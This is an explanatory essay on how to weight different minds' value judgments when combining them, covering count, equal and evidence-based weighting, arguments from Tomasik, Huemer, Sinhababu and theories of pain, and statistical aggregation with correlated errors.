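# Weighting minds by the number of their judgments or the evidence behind them

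## Why some minds might count for more than others

Weighting minds means deciding how much each mind's view of what is good or bad counts when combining many such views into one assessment. A government has to do this when it weighs the interests of people against those of farm animals, and so does anyone who believes that the right act depends on what everyone affected wants or feels. The familiar approach gives each individual the same weight. A less familiar one weights each mind by the number of value judgments it makes, or by the evidence behind them, so one large mind can outweigh many small ones.

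Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, approaches the problem through a series of imaginary universes. In an empty universe, nothing matters, because nobody is there to care. A second universe contains one organism, Chris, who cares only about an ethical duty to build domino towers. Since no other ethical view exists there, it is right in a "quasi-universal" sense for Chris to build them. Tomasik then adds Dorothy, whose only goal is to stop domino towers from being built, so Chris and Dorothy can't both get what they want. If Dorothy holds her view twice as strongly as Chris holds his, Tomasik argues, her view in some sense "exists" twice as much, so it deserves twice as much consideration and Chris should not build the towers.

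Repeating the step for any finite number of organisms gives preference utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together. The organisms need not be able to say what they want. Tomasik also imagines a universe whose only inhabitant is a mouse in pain. The mouse has no thought like "I wish this would stop", but its preference still counts because the pain matters to it.

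The argument depends heavily on its first step, the claim that domino towers became worth building when Chris appeared. Someone who thinks that pleasure or knowledge is good regardless of anyone's attitude to it has no reason to accept this claim, though they may still want to weight minds on other grounds.

### The weighted sum

Call any state of a mind that rates something as good or bad a judgment, whether it is a considered moral verdict or a felt pain. Let r be the amount by which a mind rates option A above option B, so that r is negative for a mind that prefers B. Let w be the mind's weight, the number that multiplies its rating before anyone adds the ratings up. With n minds, the combined verdict is

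V = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

and a positive V favors A. To get an average instead of a sum, divide V by the total weight, w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ. While the minds and their weights stay fixed, the sum and the average always pick the same option; they can disagree once an option changes which minds exist.

For Chris and Dorothy, let A be building the towers. If each has a weight of 1 and their ratings are +1 and −2, then V is −1. V would also be −1 if Dorothy had a rating of −1 and a weight of 2, but that would mean something different. Her rating reflects how much she minds domino towers, while her weight applies to every question, so doubling it would double her influence even on questions she barely cares about.

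DeGrazia (2008) made a similar distinction for animals, and Tomasik discusses it in a later essay, *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?*, on the website Reducing Suffering. If a blow causes a human 10 units of suffering and a raccoon 5, hitting the human is worse even though every unit counts equally. DeGrazia calls this unequal interests, and in the formula it is a difference in r. If the blow causes 5 units in each and hitting the human is still worse, the human receives unequal consideration, which is a difference in w. Tomasik doubts that the distinction stays clear in practice, because no one can measure suffering directly, and the number a person assigns to the raccoon may already reflect how much that person cares about raccoons.

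The story of Chris and Dorothy specifies how strong the preferences are but doesn't justify the weights. Elsewhere in the same essay, Tomasik asks whose preferences to add up and with what weights, and considers several options. Economists measure preferences by willingness to pay, which favors the rich. Weights based on bargaining power give nothing to animals, babies and future people, unless someone powerful cares about them. Equal weights sound fairer, but they leave open what counts as one individual and how to measure the strength of its preferences. Differences in brain capacity might justify different weights. Tomasik is unsure how steeply weights should rise with brain capacity, but worries that without any such weighting, plants and bacteria could dominate the total.

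### Three weighting rules and an example

Equal weighting gives every mind the same weight, whatever its size. Count weighting makes a mind's weight proportional to the number of judgments it makes. Evidence weighting makes it proportional to the information those judgments carry about a shared question. The last two give the same weights when each judgment adds the same amount of new information, but they differ when judgments are correlated, such as when a mind bases a hundred judgments on one first impression.

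"Mind size" is a looser term, referring to how much processing or experience a mind contains. The choice of measure matters because a ranking by neurons need not match a ranking by what the animal can do. The Reducing Suffering essay gives figures of 950,000 neurons for a bee and 100 billion for a human, but it also quotes a survey of animal behavior that lists 59 distinct behaviors for honeybee workers and 22 for North American moose. None of these figures is a count of judgments, and inferring judgments from neurons or behaviors requires a further theory of what goes on inside the animal.

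An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. One large mind makes 1,000 judgments about options A and B, and on average it rates A 0.2 above B. Each of 400 small minds makes a single judgment, rating A 0.4 below B. Assume for now that both numbers are on the same scale.

Count weighting: (1,000 × 0.2) + (400 × 1 × −0.4) = 200 − 160 = +40

Equal weighting: (1 × 0.2) + (400 × 1 × −0.4) = 0.2 − 160 = −159.8

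Count weighting favors A and equal weighting favors B, even though the judgments are the same. Dividing by the total weight gives averages of about +0.03 for count weighting and −0.40 for equal weighting, which leaves the winners unchanged. Count weighting in effect pools all 1,400 judgments and ignores which mind each came from. Equal weighting groups judgments by mind, so one mind's 1,000 judgments add up to a single vote.

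Many people will want a weighting somewhere in between, but the large mind prevails only if its weight is more than 800 times that of a small one, so a vague feeling that it counts for more does not settle the case. Someone who thinks it is worth a hundred small minds still has to choose B, by a wide margin. The large mind's lead under count weighting is also smaller than the figure of 1,000 suggests, since another 100 small minds with the same opinion would produce a tie.

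The number of judgments is not enough by itself, which is why the formula keeps r and w separate. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, reject a theory that a person's well-being is proportional to the number of their desires that are satisfied. Someone with a strong desire for a good job and a weak one for a new bicycle is better off getting the job, but the two outcomes come out equal on this theory because each satisfies one desire. Using the percentage of desires satisfied has the same problem, since it also ignores strength.

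### Two reasons for giving a mind more weight

Two relatives are choosing a nursing home for a man who can no longer speak. One has visited both homes thirty times, at all hours, and the other has read the brochures. How well he would live in each home does not depend on what they think, but the first relative's opinions are better evidence of it, so it makes sense to listen to them more. On the evidence reading, all judgments of value are likewise fallible signs of a value that does not depend on them.

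Now suppose some friends are deciding where to eat. If they enjoy the dinner, it is good because they enjoy it, and there is no further fact about which restaurant is correct. A friend who has eaten at one of the places thirty times can tell the others what to expect, but her enjoyment does not count thirty times as much as theirs. On this constitutive reading, judgments, or the preferences they express, make things valuable. The example of Chris and Dorothy fits this reading, since nothing in their universe makes towers good or bad apart from what the two of them think.

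Both readings can support unequal weights, but for different reasons. On the evidence reading, a mind counts for more if it is more informative. Romeijn shows in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling* that, under certain modelling assumptions, the weights in a combined opinion match "truth-conduciveness", roughly how well each person's opinion tracks the truth. A person's weight should therefore fall if they turn out to be biased or badly informed. On the constitutive reading, a mind counts for more if it contains more of whatever makes things matter, such as wanting or pain. Ignorance is then no reason to count a mind for less, because a mouse that misunderstands the cause of its pain is in just as much pain.

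If the large mind's 1,000 judgments are treated as evidence, the question is whether they add new information, as thirty separate visits to a place would, or repeat the same information, as thirty readings of one brochure would. If they are treated as value, the question is whether a mind that makes 1,000 judgments has 1,000 times as much at stake as a mind that makes one. A person could think that the judgments add new information but that the mind doesn't have 1,000 times as much at stake, or the reverse. Evidence weighting makes sense only if the judgments are treated as evidence, because it assumes they are about a question that has an answer.

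### Comparing minds and comparing populations

The example assumed that the large mind's 0.2 and a small mind's 0.4 lie on one scale. That is an interpersonal comparison, a comparison of how well things go for different individuals. Greaves and Lederman distinguish two forms. A level comparison is a claim that one person is better off than another, for example that almost anyone alive today is better off than the average slave in ancient Rome. A unit comparison compares one person's gain or loss with another's. For example, when Donald gives $5 to a charity that supplies mosquito nets, he loses far less than the child who gets a net can expect to gain. The weighted sum depends on unit comparisons because it sets one mind's gain against another's loss.

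These comparisons are hard to ground in preferences alone. Each person's preferences give a separate ranking of outcomes, and nothing obvious in the rankings fixes an exchange rate between them. The same difficulty affects weights, because doubling all the numbers on one mind's scale and halving its weight leaves every product in the sum unchanged. "This mind has a weight of 1,000" therefore has no definite meaning until something fixes the scale. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived a weighted sum of individual utilities from postulates about ethical and personal preferences. On Harsanyi's analysis, whether the weights have an objective basis or rest on value judgments depends on how much factual information there is about the individuals.

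Weights also matter in population ethics, which deals with choices that affect how many people ever live and who they are. Greaves's examples in *Population axiology* include whether to have another child and how much to do to keep climate change from shrinking the population the Earth can sustain. Work in this field usually describes an outcome by listing who exists and how well each life goes. If minds have unequal weights, the description must also include each mind's weight. This raises new questions, such as how many small minds it would take to match the value of creating one large one.

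### Where the idea comes from

Much of the informal debate has been about brains. In the forum thread *Sentience and brain size*, Tomasik (2009) discussed a suggestion from several people that the capacity for suffering grows with the amount of neural tissue. In its favor, the hands have far more neurons devoted to them than the back does, and touch on the hands is finer and somewhat more intense. Against it, men have about 4 billion more brain cells than women, yet few people would conclude that men feel more, or that a child's pain matters less than an adult's. A forum member called DanielLC compared the brain to a market of a million people. When something bad happens to the market, each part is affected in its own way, so the market feels about a million times as much pain as one person would. On this view, a bigger brain has more parts for the pain to affect. Tomasik replied that he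 still felt like only one mind.

The stakes in that thread were insects. Take 10¹⁸ of them, discount by a 0.1 probability that they are sentient at all and by a further factor of 0.001 for weaker feeling, and there remain the equivalent of 10¹⁴ humans, against some 10¹⁰ actual ones. Even a thousandfold discount leaves insects far ahead. Tomasik added that a single best guess is the wrong thing to plug in. A probability of just 0.2 that insects suffer at least half as much as humans puts the expected ratio at 0.1 or more, a hundred times the figure in the first calculation. (The post calls 0.1 an upper bound, but 0.2 × 0.5 is a floor.)

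Later writers have offered more direct arguments for giving larger brains more weight. The Reducing Suffering essay reports one from Robert Wiblin, who imagines a "Mouse+" that has a mouse's brain plus a lot of extra machinery, and can do everything the mouse can and more. It would seem odd for the extra machinery to count for nothing, which supports giving Mouse+ some additional weight but doesn't settle how much. *On Moral Scaling Laws* describes conditions under which weight would rise linearly with brain size. If good and bad feelings came from each cortical minicolumn, a small column of brain cells, responding largely on its own, the columns' contributions could be added up. The essay offers this as an example of how feeling might work and expects the real causes to be much more complicated. Still, the example is close to a rationale for count weighting, because each small part of a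 brain would count as something like a vote.

Defenders of animals often appeal to the principle of equal consideration of interests, which does not require giving every animal equal weight. Literary Hub's *Will Humanity Ever Fully Include the Nonhuman World in Its Moral Circle* notes that it is compatible with many views about how an elephant's life compares with an ant's. The principle forbids discounting an interest because of whose it is, but does not specify how large each interest is.

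Preference utilitarians use a weighted sum of individuals' preferences, but they don't agree on the weights. One popular argument for equal weights is that people should choose as if they were about to become a random individual, with an equal chance of being anyone. Tomasik objects that this assumes the equality it is meant to support. The chance of becoming an individual could just as easily be higher for those with larger brains or more power, and the thought experiment gives no reason to rule this out.

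The evidence reading also draws on the study of how to combine the opinions of a group. *Opinion Pooling* surveys this work. In linear pooling, the group's probability is a weighted average of its members' probabilities. If one forecaster puts the chance of rain at 0.3 and another at 0.7, equal weights give 0.5, while weights of three quarters on the first and one quarter on the second give 0.4. The formula has the same form as the weighted average of ratings. But there is a fact about whether it rains, and forecasters build up track records. Applying the method to value assumes that there are also facts for value judgments to get right, and there is no obvious way to check whose judgments have been right in the past.

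Nobody has combined these ideas into a complete theory. Arguments about brains mostly concern how much feeling there is, and barely address what anyone's judgments are evidence for. Work on pooling treats each person as a single source, so it rarely considers the number of judgments inside one head. Even within the debate about brains, the Reducing Suffering essay reviews arguments on both sides at length and remains "genuinely undecided", concluding only that neither pure size weighting nor pure equality is quite right.

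## When a mind's judgments are evidence of value

On the evidence reading, a judgment of value earns weight the way a witness's statement does. Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, describes a detective who separately interviews six people who saw a getaway car. Two give the license number X78 41A, and the other four each give a different number. The detective can be fairly confident in X78 41A even though most of the witnesses are wrong. There are about 2.2 billion possible six-character plates and only 15 pairs of witnesses, so if everyone had picked a plate at random, the chance of any match would be about 1 in 145 million.

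The detective's reasoning would fail if each witness had seen a different car, because their statements would answer different questions. It would also fail if nobody had seen the plate, or if the robbers had fitted a false one, because then all six could agree and be wrong. Judgments of value likewise have to answer a common question, be somewhat sensitive to the true answer, and have errors that are not all shared. The sensitivity can be modest. Huemer notes that the witnesses have to do better than chance but don't have to be right more than half the time.

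### Sinhababu's two arguments for hedonism

Moral judgments have no track record that anyone can check, so Sinhababu's *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* proposes testing the mental process behind them on other topics. The reliability of a process is the share of its beliefs that are true. If a process produces 1,000 beliefs and 954 are true, someone who knows nothing else about one of those beliefs should give it a probability of 95.4%.

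Sinhababu applies this test to phenomenal introspection, which means attending to what an experience is like. When people introspect on hearing a sound, they believe, correctly, that the experience has volume, and when they introspect on pleasure, they come to believe that it is good. Since introspection is reliable about experience in general, Sinhababu infers that the belief about pleasure is probably correct too. Galileo could similarly trust a telescope to show Jupiter's moons after it had proved accurate for distant objects on Earth.

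The other premise of the Reliability Argument is that no other process is reliable about morality unless it starts from true moral beliefs. Societies have disagreed about slavery, the treatment of animals and even whether genocide is permissible, so the processes that produce most moral beliefs must often produce false ones. The two premises together imply that pleasure is probably the only good thing and displeasure the only bad one.

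The weak point is the step from volume to goodness. That a sound is loud is a description of what hearing it is like. "Pleasure feels good" is a description of the same kind, but "pleasure is good" seems to go further, and a record of accuracy about the first kind of claim may not carry over to the second. Sinhababu's answer is that goodness just is pleasure, so introspection can detect one by detecting the other. That claim is the conclusion of a separate argument, the Universality Argument:

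1. Something is good if and only if it should please all possible moral perceivers.
2. Something should please a perceiver if and only if it makes that perceiver's pleasure accurate.
3. Pleasure is the one thing that makes pleasure accurate for all possible moral perceivers.

So pleasure is goodness. The third premise depends on the theory that accuracy is sameness. A quotation is accurate if it repeats the speaker's words, and "vroom vroom" is accurate if it sounds like a car. Likewise, pleasure at someone else's pleasure is accurate because it is the same as its object, whoever feels it. The usual causes of pleasure differ between kinds of beings, so they can't provide a universal standard of accuracy.

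But many accurate representations don't resemble their objects. The word "loud" can be printed in small type. Bain's *Evaluativist Accounts of Pain's Unpleasantness* gives the example of a visual experience of a cube, which is not itself cuboid. Sinhababu disagrees about shapes, holding that a person sees a shape accurately by having the same shape in their visual field. The main reason for treating accuracy as sameness, though, is that it makes morality universal, and this won't persuade someone who doubts that morality is universal.

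The evidence in the Reliability Argument is a belief that someone forms by introspection. A mouse in pain may have no such belief, but its pain is still bad. Sinhababu argues that if animals have experiences of sound, those experiences have volume, and if they have pleasure, it is good. The conclusion therefore applies to minds that feel but do not reason, even if they provide no evidence for it.

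The Universality Argument treats feelings as representations, so a creature doesn't need to reason in order to represent something as good or bad. However, Sinhababu defines a moral perceiver as anyone who could have pleasant or unpleasant feelings and take them to represent objective features of reality. It is unclear whether a mouse takes its feelings this way, but its pleasure is good whether or not it does.

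Neither argument supports weighting minds by how many moral opinions they hold. If Sinhababu is right about reliability, a person's thousands of opinions on property, sex and loyalty add almost nothing to the evidence. The Universality Argument concerns how every possible perceiver should feel, so it does not depend on anyone's actual feelings. Both arguments imply that equally strong pleasures are equally good, whoever has them, so a large mind would matter more only if it had more or stronger pleasure.

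### Evolution and shared errors

The philosopher Sharon Street has given an influential reason to think that judgments of value share errors. Huemer sets out this kind of argument, known as evolutionary debunking, before replying to it. Natural selection favors accurate beliefs about where predators are because they help an animal survive. Judgments of value instead set an animal's goals, and the goals that spread are those that lead to more offspring, whether or not they are objectively good. It would therefore be a coincidence if the goals that evolution favored matched the true values.

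Street argues that reflection can't correct evolution's influence on our judgments of value, because people can only test some of these judgments against others. If evolution has distorted all of them, the judgments used as tests are distorted too. Huemer describes Street's conclusion as a form of subjectivism, which is close to the constitutive reading. If value depends on what creatures value, there is no independent truth about value for evolution to have led them away from.

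Huemer is a realist, meaning that he thinks some claims about value are true regardless of anyone's attitudes. He makes two replies, one of which is the story of the witnesses. Even if only a third of people's moral intuitions were accurate, the accurate ones would tend to fit together and the mistaken ones would not, so a careful thinker might still pick out the accurate ones. This works only if the mistakes don't fit together too, and they would if they all came from one bias. Someone with such intuitions might be unable to tell them from accurate ones.

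The other reply deals with that problem by identifying intuitions that we would expect evolution to favor, such as that people owe much more to their own children than to strangers, or that human interests count for vastly more than those of animals. These are the intuitions to distrust. Learning where an intuition came from doesn't show that it is false, but it can remove the reason to rely on it. Huemer also advises distrusting intuitions that favor oneself or one's own culture, and those that few other people share.

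Whether adding more minds helps also depends on whether their biases run in the same direction. If every parent overrates a different child, averaging the parents' judgments favors no particular child. But if humans overrate human interests compared with those of pigs, they all err in the same direction, and adding another billion human judges would not reduce the error.

Sinhababu accepts most of the debunking argument and uses it against every source of moral belief except introspection. Evolution may explain why sugar tastes pleasant, but Sinhababu claims that the pleasure is good whatever causes it. This reply is only as strong as the earlier step from the volume of a sound to the goodness of a pleasure.

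### Why some intuitions deserve more trust

Huemer trusts what he calls formal intuitions most. An example is that if option A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must also be better than C. Such principles don't imply that anything is good or bad, so emotion, culture and evolution are unlikely to distort them. Intuitions about particular cases are more prone to bias. Broad generalizations have a different weakness, because people tend to judge them by typical examples and overlook unusual ones.

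One of Huemer's cases shows how a formal principle can challenge a widespread moral view. Most people think it is wrong to harm one person in certain ways to give someone else a slightly larger benefit. Suppose that one action costs Pat 1 unit of well-being and gives Quinn 2, while another costs Quinn 1 and gives Pat 2. On the common view, each action could be wrong. But doing both leaves Pat and Quinn each 1 unit better off, which hardly seems wrong, and it is a plausible formal principle that if two actions are each wrong, doing both is wrong. These claims can't all be true. Huemer thinks the common view may be the false one, though he allows other responses, such as denying that the second harm is still of the forbidden kind once someone has also done the first.

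If Huemer is right, one well-founded principle may count for more than a thousand verdicts on particular cases. The number of intuitions still matters, since he wants a large body of them that fit together and that many people share, but only after we heavily discount the biased ones. A mind therefore doesn't automatically get more weight for making more judgments.

This approach would tie weight to the capacity for abstract thought. Huemer defines intuitions as intellectual appearances, or how things seem to someone who considers them before reasoning about them, and he excludes emotions, likes and dislikes. A mouse's pain would not qualify, however intense it was. Formal principles alone also can't settle much, because they can show that someone's ratings are inconsistent but not whether a sheep's broken leg is worse than a farmer's lost income.

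### Pain as a report and pain as a command

A felt pain might still be evidence in another way, depending on what kind of state it is. On Bain's evaluativist account, a pain in the toe is an experience that represents the toe as being in a certain condition, such as damaged. The pain is unpleasant if it also represents that condition as bad for the person who has it. Like vision, it can be accurate or inaccurate. It also comes in degrees, since one injury can feel worse than another, just as one wall can look brighter than another. The strength of such a pain could therefore serve as a reading of how bad the injury is.

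Klein (2015), in *Imperativism*, defends a rival view that pains are commands. On this view, the whole content of an ache in the ankle is "Don't put weight on me!" In general, a pain is a command to keep a body part from some kind of action, and the command's priority accounts for the pain's intensity. Barlassina and Khan Hayward (2019), in *More of me! Less of me!*, extend the idea to all pleasant and unpleasant experience, with unpleasant experiences commanding "Less of me!"

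The difference matters because commands don't have truth conditions. Ben can obey or disobey "Ben, close the door!", but unlike "Ben is closing the door", it can't be true or false. In *Imperatives, phantom pains, and hallucination by presupposition* (2011), Klein uses this to explain phantom pain, which amputees feel in a missing limb. Klein argues that the pain falsely presupposes that the limb is there, but isn't itself false. It is like being told to close the door in a room without one.

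Imperativists can easily explain why pain moves people to act. Evaluativists reply that commands don't always move people. Bain points out that a child can order you to stand up without giving you any inclination to, whereas having your hand in painfully hot water gives you a reason to pull it out.

If pains are commands, they still favor some states of the body over others, but they are not estimates that could be right or wrong. Averaging "Protect the ankle!" with "Protect the wrist!" would not bring us closer to the truth. But a command can be evidence without being true or false. If a stranger shouts "Duck!", you have good reason to believe that something is flying toward your head.

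In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) argues that valence, the pleasant or unpleasant side of a feeling, reliably carries information about what helps or harms an organism, and that this explains its role in learning and decisions. He concludes that even imperativists should accept that valence represents value, whatever else it does. He also argues that a command to act should show up in brain areas close to those that plan movement, while researchers find valence signals mainly elsewhere, including a region just behind the eyes.

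The value in question is adaptive value, though. Natural selection fixed what counts as good or bad in this sense, and learning extended it to other things, as when a person who gets sick after eating chicken is repelled by chicken for weeks. On Carruthers's account, every organism capable of this kind of learning has valence. That includes almost all living creatures, even snails and many insects. Together they produce a huge number of readings, but on this account the readings are of threats and benefits to survival and reproduction. Using them as evidence of moral value requires a further reason to connect adaptive value with moral value, and the debunking argument is an objection to that connection.

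On Bain's evaluativist view, the badness that a pain in an injured ankle represents belongs to the ankle, not to the pain. Yet an anesthetic would leave the ankle just as injured, and most people would say that it made things better. Critics ask why representing something as bad should itself be bad. If you believe that you have a terminal illness and that this is bad for you, the belief doesn't seem to add a second misfortune. Bain replies that pain differs from belief because in pain the badness seems present to you. Klein, who treats pain as a command, has to separate pain from its badness altogether because, as *Pain vs Suffering* puts it, "there's nothing intrinsically bad about a command." A method that used pains only as evidence about injuries would miss much of what people care about in pain.

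### "This is bad for me" and the common question

Suppose that a sheep and a goat each have an infected foot, and that each animal's pain represents its own foot as bad for it. If the animals could put this into words, both would say "this is bad for me", but each would be talking about itself. Because the claims are about different subjects, pooling them doesn't estimate a single value. Two thermometers in the same patient that read 38.8°C and 39.2°C suggest a temperature of about 39°C, but readings of 37°C and 41°C from two patients don't suggest that either has a temperature of 39°C.

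It may still make sense to add the sheep's pain to the goat's to measure the total harm, but this treats the pains as part of what matters, not as evidence about it. Within one animal, by contrast, many signals can be evidence about the same thing. A thousand nerve signals from the sheep's foot might together give a more precise reading of how bad the infection is, but they would not make it a thousand times worse.

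Someone could reply that both pains support the same general claim, such as "pain is bad". If the sheep's pain is bad for the sheep and the goat's is bad for the goat, an observer has two instances of a pattern, and can be more confident with more instances that it holds for other animals too. Sinhababu generalizes this way from one person's introspection to everyone's pleasure.

The reply works, but it gives little support to weighting minds by their number of judgments. Once ten thousand sheep have judged that pain is bad, another sheep's judgment adds hardly any evidence for that claim, though that sheep's pain is no less important. The general claim that pain is bad also can't settle most conflicts. If one policy would hurt the sheep and another would hurt the goat, the choice depends on how much each animal would suffer, which is again a separate question for each animal.

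Considered moral judgments are more likely to address the same question. Two people who disagree about whether a town should close a farm, taking everyone's interests into account, can be disagreeing about the same thing. But these are also the judgments that Street and Sinhababu give most reason to distrust, and few if any animals make them. Evidence weighting therefore applies most clearly to human moral opinions, and the animals whose interests are at stake are involved mainly as the subject of those opinions.

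### Pooling beliefs and pooling preferences

Social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual views into collective ones, makes a similar distinction. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, contrasts preferences with estimates of fact, such as whether an ox weighs 453 kg. (Slavkovik calls the estimates "value judgments", but they don't concern moral value.) Somebody can check these estimates by weighing the ox, so it makes sense to give more influence to people who are better at guessing weights. No single preference is right for everyone. A person who likes beer with caviar is not making a mistake, and each person's preference should have equal influence.

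Most real decisions involve both, which is a problem for the principle that society should prefer whatever everyone prefers. Two farmers might each stake a field on tomorrow's weather, one sure it will rain and the other sure it won't. Both want to bet, but only because they disagree about the forecast, so their agreement is a poor reason to think the bet is good. Economists call this spurious unanimity.

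Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, avoid it by applying the principle only in special cases. One of their theorems uses choices that depend on events to which everyone assigns almost the same probabilities, such as where a roulette ball will land. Agreement in these cases implies that society should maximize a weighted sum of individual utilities, but does not constrain what society should believe. Pivato (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, reached a similar result using only preferences that stay stable as people learn more.

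Another theorem by Pivato and Tchouante uses choices with two possible outcomes, which everyone ranks in the same order. People can then disagree only about which option makes the better outcome more likely. If each person has definite probabilities, society's probabilities must be a weighted average of theirs. This time the theorem does not constrain how much each person's welfare counts. Pivato and Tchouante call the choice of collective beliefs an "epistemic problem" and the choice of a welfare function an "ethical problem", and they see no reason why one theorem should solve both.

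The theorems show that the weight a person earns as a judge of facts need not carry over to their welfare. They don't show that everyone's welfare should get equal weight, since a weighted sum allows unequal weights. They also leave open the choice between the evidence and constitutive readings, because the beliefs in these models concern facts such as the weather, and the models take each person's utility as given. Someone who accepts the evidence reading thinks people can also be right or wrong about what is good, and so wants to treat part of the ethical problem as epistemic.

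A choice between two barns for 400 hens involves both kinds of weight. A vet who has studied broken bones in poultry should get far more weight than the hens in forecasting how many fractures each barn will cause. How much a fracture matters to a hen is a separate question, and the vet's expertise is no reason to count that harm for less.

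## How much weight the evidence supports

If several minds' judgments are evidence about a shared question of value, statistics can supply the weights. How much a mind should count depends on how large its errors are and whether other judgments share them.

### Numerical ratings

Let v be the true amount by which option A is better than option B. Suppose each judgment equals v plus a random error with mean zero and variance (average squared size) σ². If mind i makes nᵢ judgments with independent errors, the errors partly cancel, and the average of its judgments has variance σ²/nᵢ.

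Now combine the averages of k minds, using weights that add up to 1. The variance of the result is

w₁²σ²/n₁ + w₂²σ²/n₂ + … + wₖ²σ²/nₖ

The best weights minimize the variance of the weighted average. Increasing mind i's weight raises this variance at a rate of 2wᵢσ²/nᵢ. If two minds had different rates, moving some weight from the mind with the higher rate to the other would reduce the variance, so at the minimum all the rates are equal. This makes wᵢ proportional to nᵢ/σ², the inverse of the variance of the mind's average. When all judgments are equally accurate, σ² is the same for every mind, so each mind's weight is proportional to its number of judgments, as in count weighting.

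In the running example, where one large mind makes 1,000 judgments and 400 small minds make one each, weighting each mind equally gives an estimate no more precise than 402 judgments would give. But a large number of judgments can't make up for every kind of inaccuracy. If the large mind's errors were typically ten times the size of a small mind's, their variance would be a hundred times as large, and its 1,000 judgments should get only as much weight as 10 judgments from small minds.

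Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe a famous case of errors canceling. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that around 800 people at an English fair had guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Dietrich and List prefer the median to the average partly because a few guesses of a million pounds would greatly distort the average but barely change the median. Averaging ratings of value has the same weakness, since one mind's enormous rating can swamp the rest. Inverse-variance weights help only if someone already knows that this mind's errors are large.

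Some minds give an opinion without listing the judgments behind it. In Winkler's *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, a decision maker who knows little about a quantity asks several experts and has to combine their answers. One way is to treat each opinion as an equivalent sample, meaning the amount of data that would justify that much confidence. Suppose one vet expects 30% of a flock to break a bone and is about as sure as someone who had examined 10 hens. Another expects 20% and is about as sure as someone who had examined 100. Together, their opinions are equivalent to 23 fractures in 110 hens, or 21%. But if both vets learned from the same flock, this method counts some hens twice.

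### Yes-or-no verdicts

A mind may also report only which option it thinks is better. Suppose a judge picks the right option with probability p, whichever option that is. A verdict for A is then p/(1 − p) times as likely if A is right as it would be if B were right. With independent judges these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and each judge's weight is

ln(p/(1 − p))

Nitzan and Paroush derived weights of this kind in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), which concerns people who share a goal but differ in how well they can judge how to reach it. A judge who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. The first judge outweighs five of the second kind (2.03 in total) but not six (2.43). In both cases, the side with more weight is only slightly more likely to be right. If the better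 judge favors A and the others favor B, A has a 54% chance of being right against five opponents and a 44% chance against six.

These calculations assume that both options started out equally likely to be right. An option needs a larger lead if it started out less likely to be right, or if choosing it wrongly would be the worse mistake. Dietrich shows in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* that these considerations affect only the size of the lead needed, not the judges' weights. Two people could therefore disagree about whether it is worse to close a harmless farm or to keep a cruel one open, and still agree on how much each judge should count.

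The rule weights judges by their accuracy, without regard to fairness. A judge who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight, so that a vote for A counts in favor of B. A mind whose moral judgments were usually wrong would therefore be quite informative, provided that everyone knew this.

A verdict also doesn't show how close the decision was. Suppose three minds each make five independent judgments between A and B, each with a 60% chance of being right, and report the majority option. The first mind's judgments split 5–0 for A, and the other two minds' split 3–2 for B. B wins by two verdicts to one, but nine of the fifteen judgments favored A, so pooling the judgments would give the opposite answer. Someone who heard only the verdicts should give B a 68% chance of being right, while someone who saw the tallies should give A a 77%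 chance.

Large minds lose more in this way. If a mind makes 1,001 such judgments, its majority verdict is almost certain to be right, and the log-odds rule gives it a weight of about 23, enough to outweigh 57 minds that make one judgment each. Yet the majority of its judgments would typically outnumber the rest by about 200, enough to outweigh almost 200 of those minds.

Reporting a probability solves the problem. In the example with five judgments each, the first mind would give A a probability of 88% and the others would give B 60%. Dietrich calls reports calibrated if a person with only the shared background knowledge, on learning that someone gives a claim a probability of 88%, should also give it 88%. If the reports are calibrated and independent, we can add their log-odds without knowing how accurate each mind is. Here the sum again gives A a 77% chance.

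### Correlated errors

Dietrich calls the independence assumption "quite radical", since the judges must not influence each other and must also rely on evidence that doesn't overlap.

The running example gives reason to doubt that the errors are independent. The large mind rated A 0.2 above B on average, and the small minds rated it 0.4 below. Suppose single judgments typically miss the truth by about 1. If the errors were independent, the large mind's average should typically be within about 0.03 of the truth, and the small minds' average within about 0.05. But the two averages are 0.6 apart, ten times the gap that chance would normally produce. Either the judgments within a group share errors, or the two groups are judging different questions.

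To allow for common errors, let r be the correlation between any two errors in a group of n judgments. The variance of the group's average now has n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of rσ², all divided by n², which comes to

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

An average of m independent judgments would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number, the number of independent judgments that would carry as much information:

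m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two judgments. As the number of judgments, n, grows, the number of independent judgments they are worth, m, approaches 1/r but never passes it. With r = 0.1, the ceiling is 10. Ten judgments are worth 5.3 independent ones, a hundred are worth 9.2, and a thousand are worth 9.9. Each error has a private part and a part that the whole group shares, and averaging more judgments shrinks only the private part. When r = 1, as with exact copies, any number of judgments is worth one.

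The effective numbers now replace the raw counts as weights in the running example.

| Correlation inside the large mind | Correlation among the small minds | Effective numbers | Weighted sum | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 and 400 | 200 − 160 = +40 | A |
| 0.1 | 0 | 9.9 and 400 | 2.0 − 160 = −158 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 9.9 and 2.0 | 2.0 − 0.8 = +1.2 | A |

The winner changes twice, although no mind changes its rating. If the large mind bases its judgments on a few first impressions and the small minds judge separately, the small minds win easily. If the small minds all follow the same instinct, they count for about as much as two independent judges. When the correlation among the large mind's own judgments is 0.1, the large mind wins if the correlation among the small minds is above about 0.2.

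In the table, the large mind's errors are assumed to be independent of the small minds' errors. If an additional error, such as an evolved bias, affected every judgment in both groups equally, the best weights would stay the same, but the answer would be less reliable than the effective numbers indicate. An additional error that affected one group more than the other would change the best weights too.

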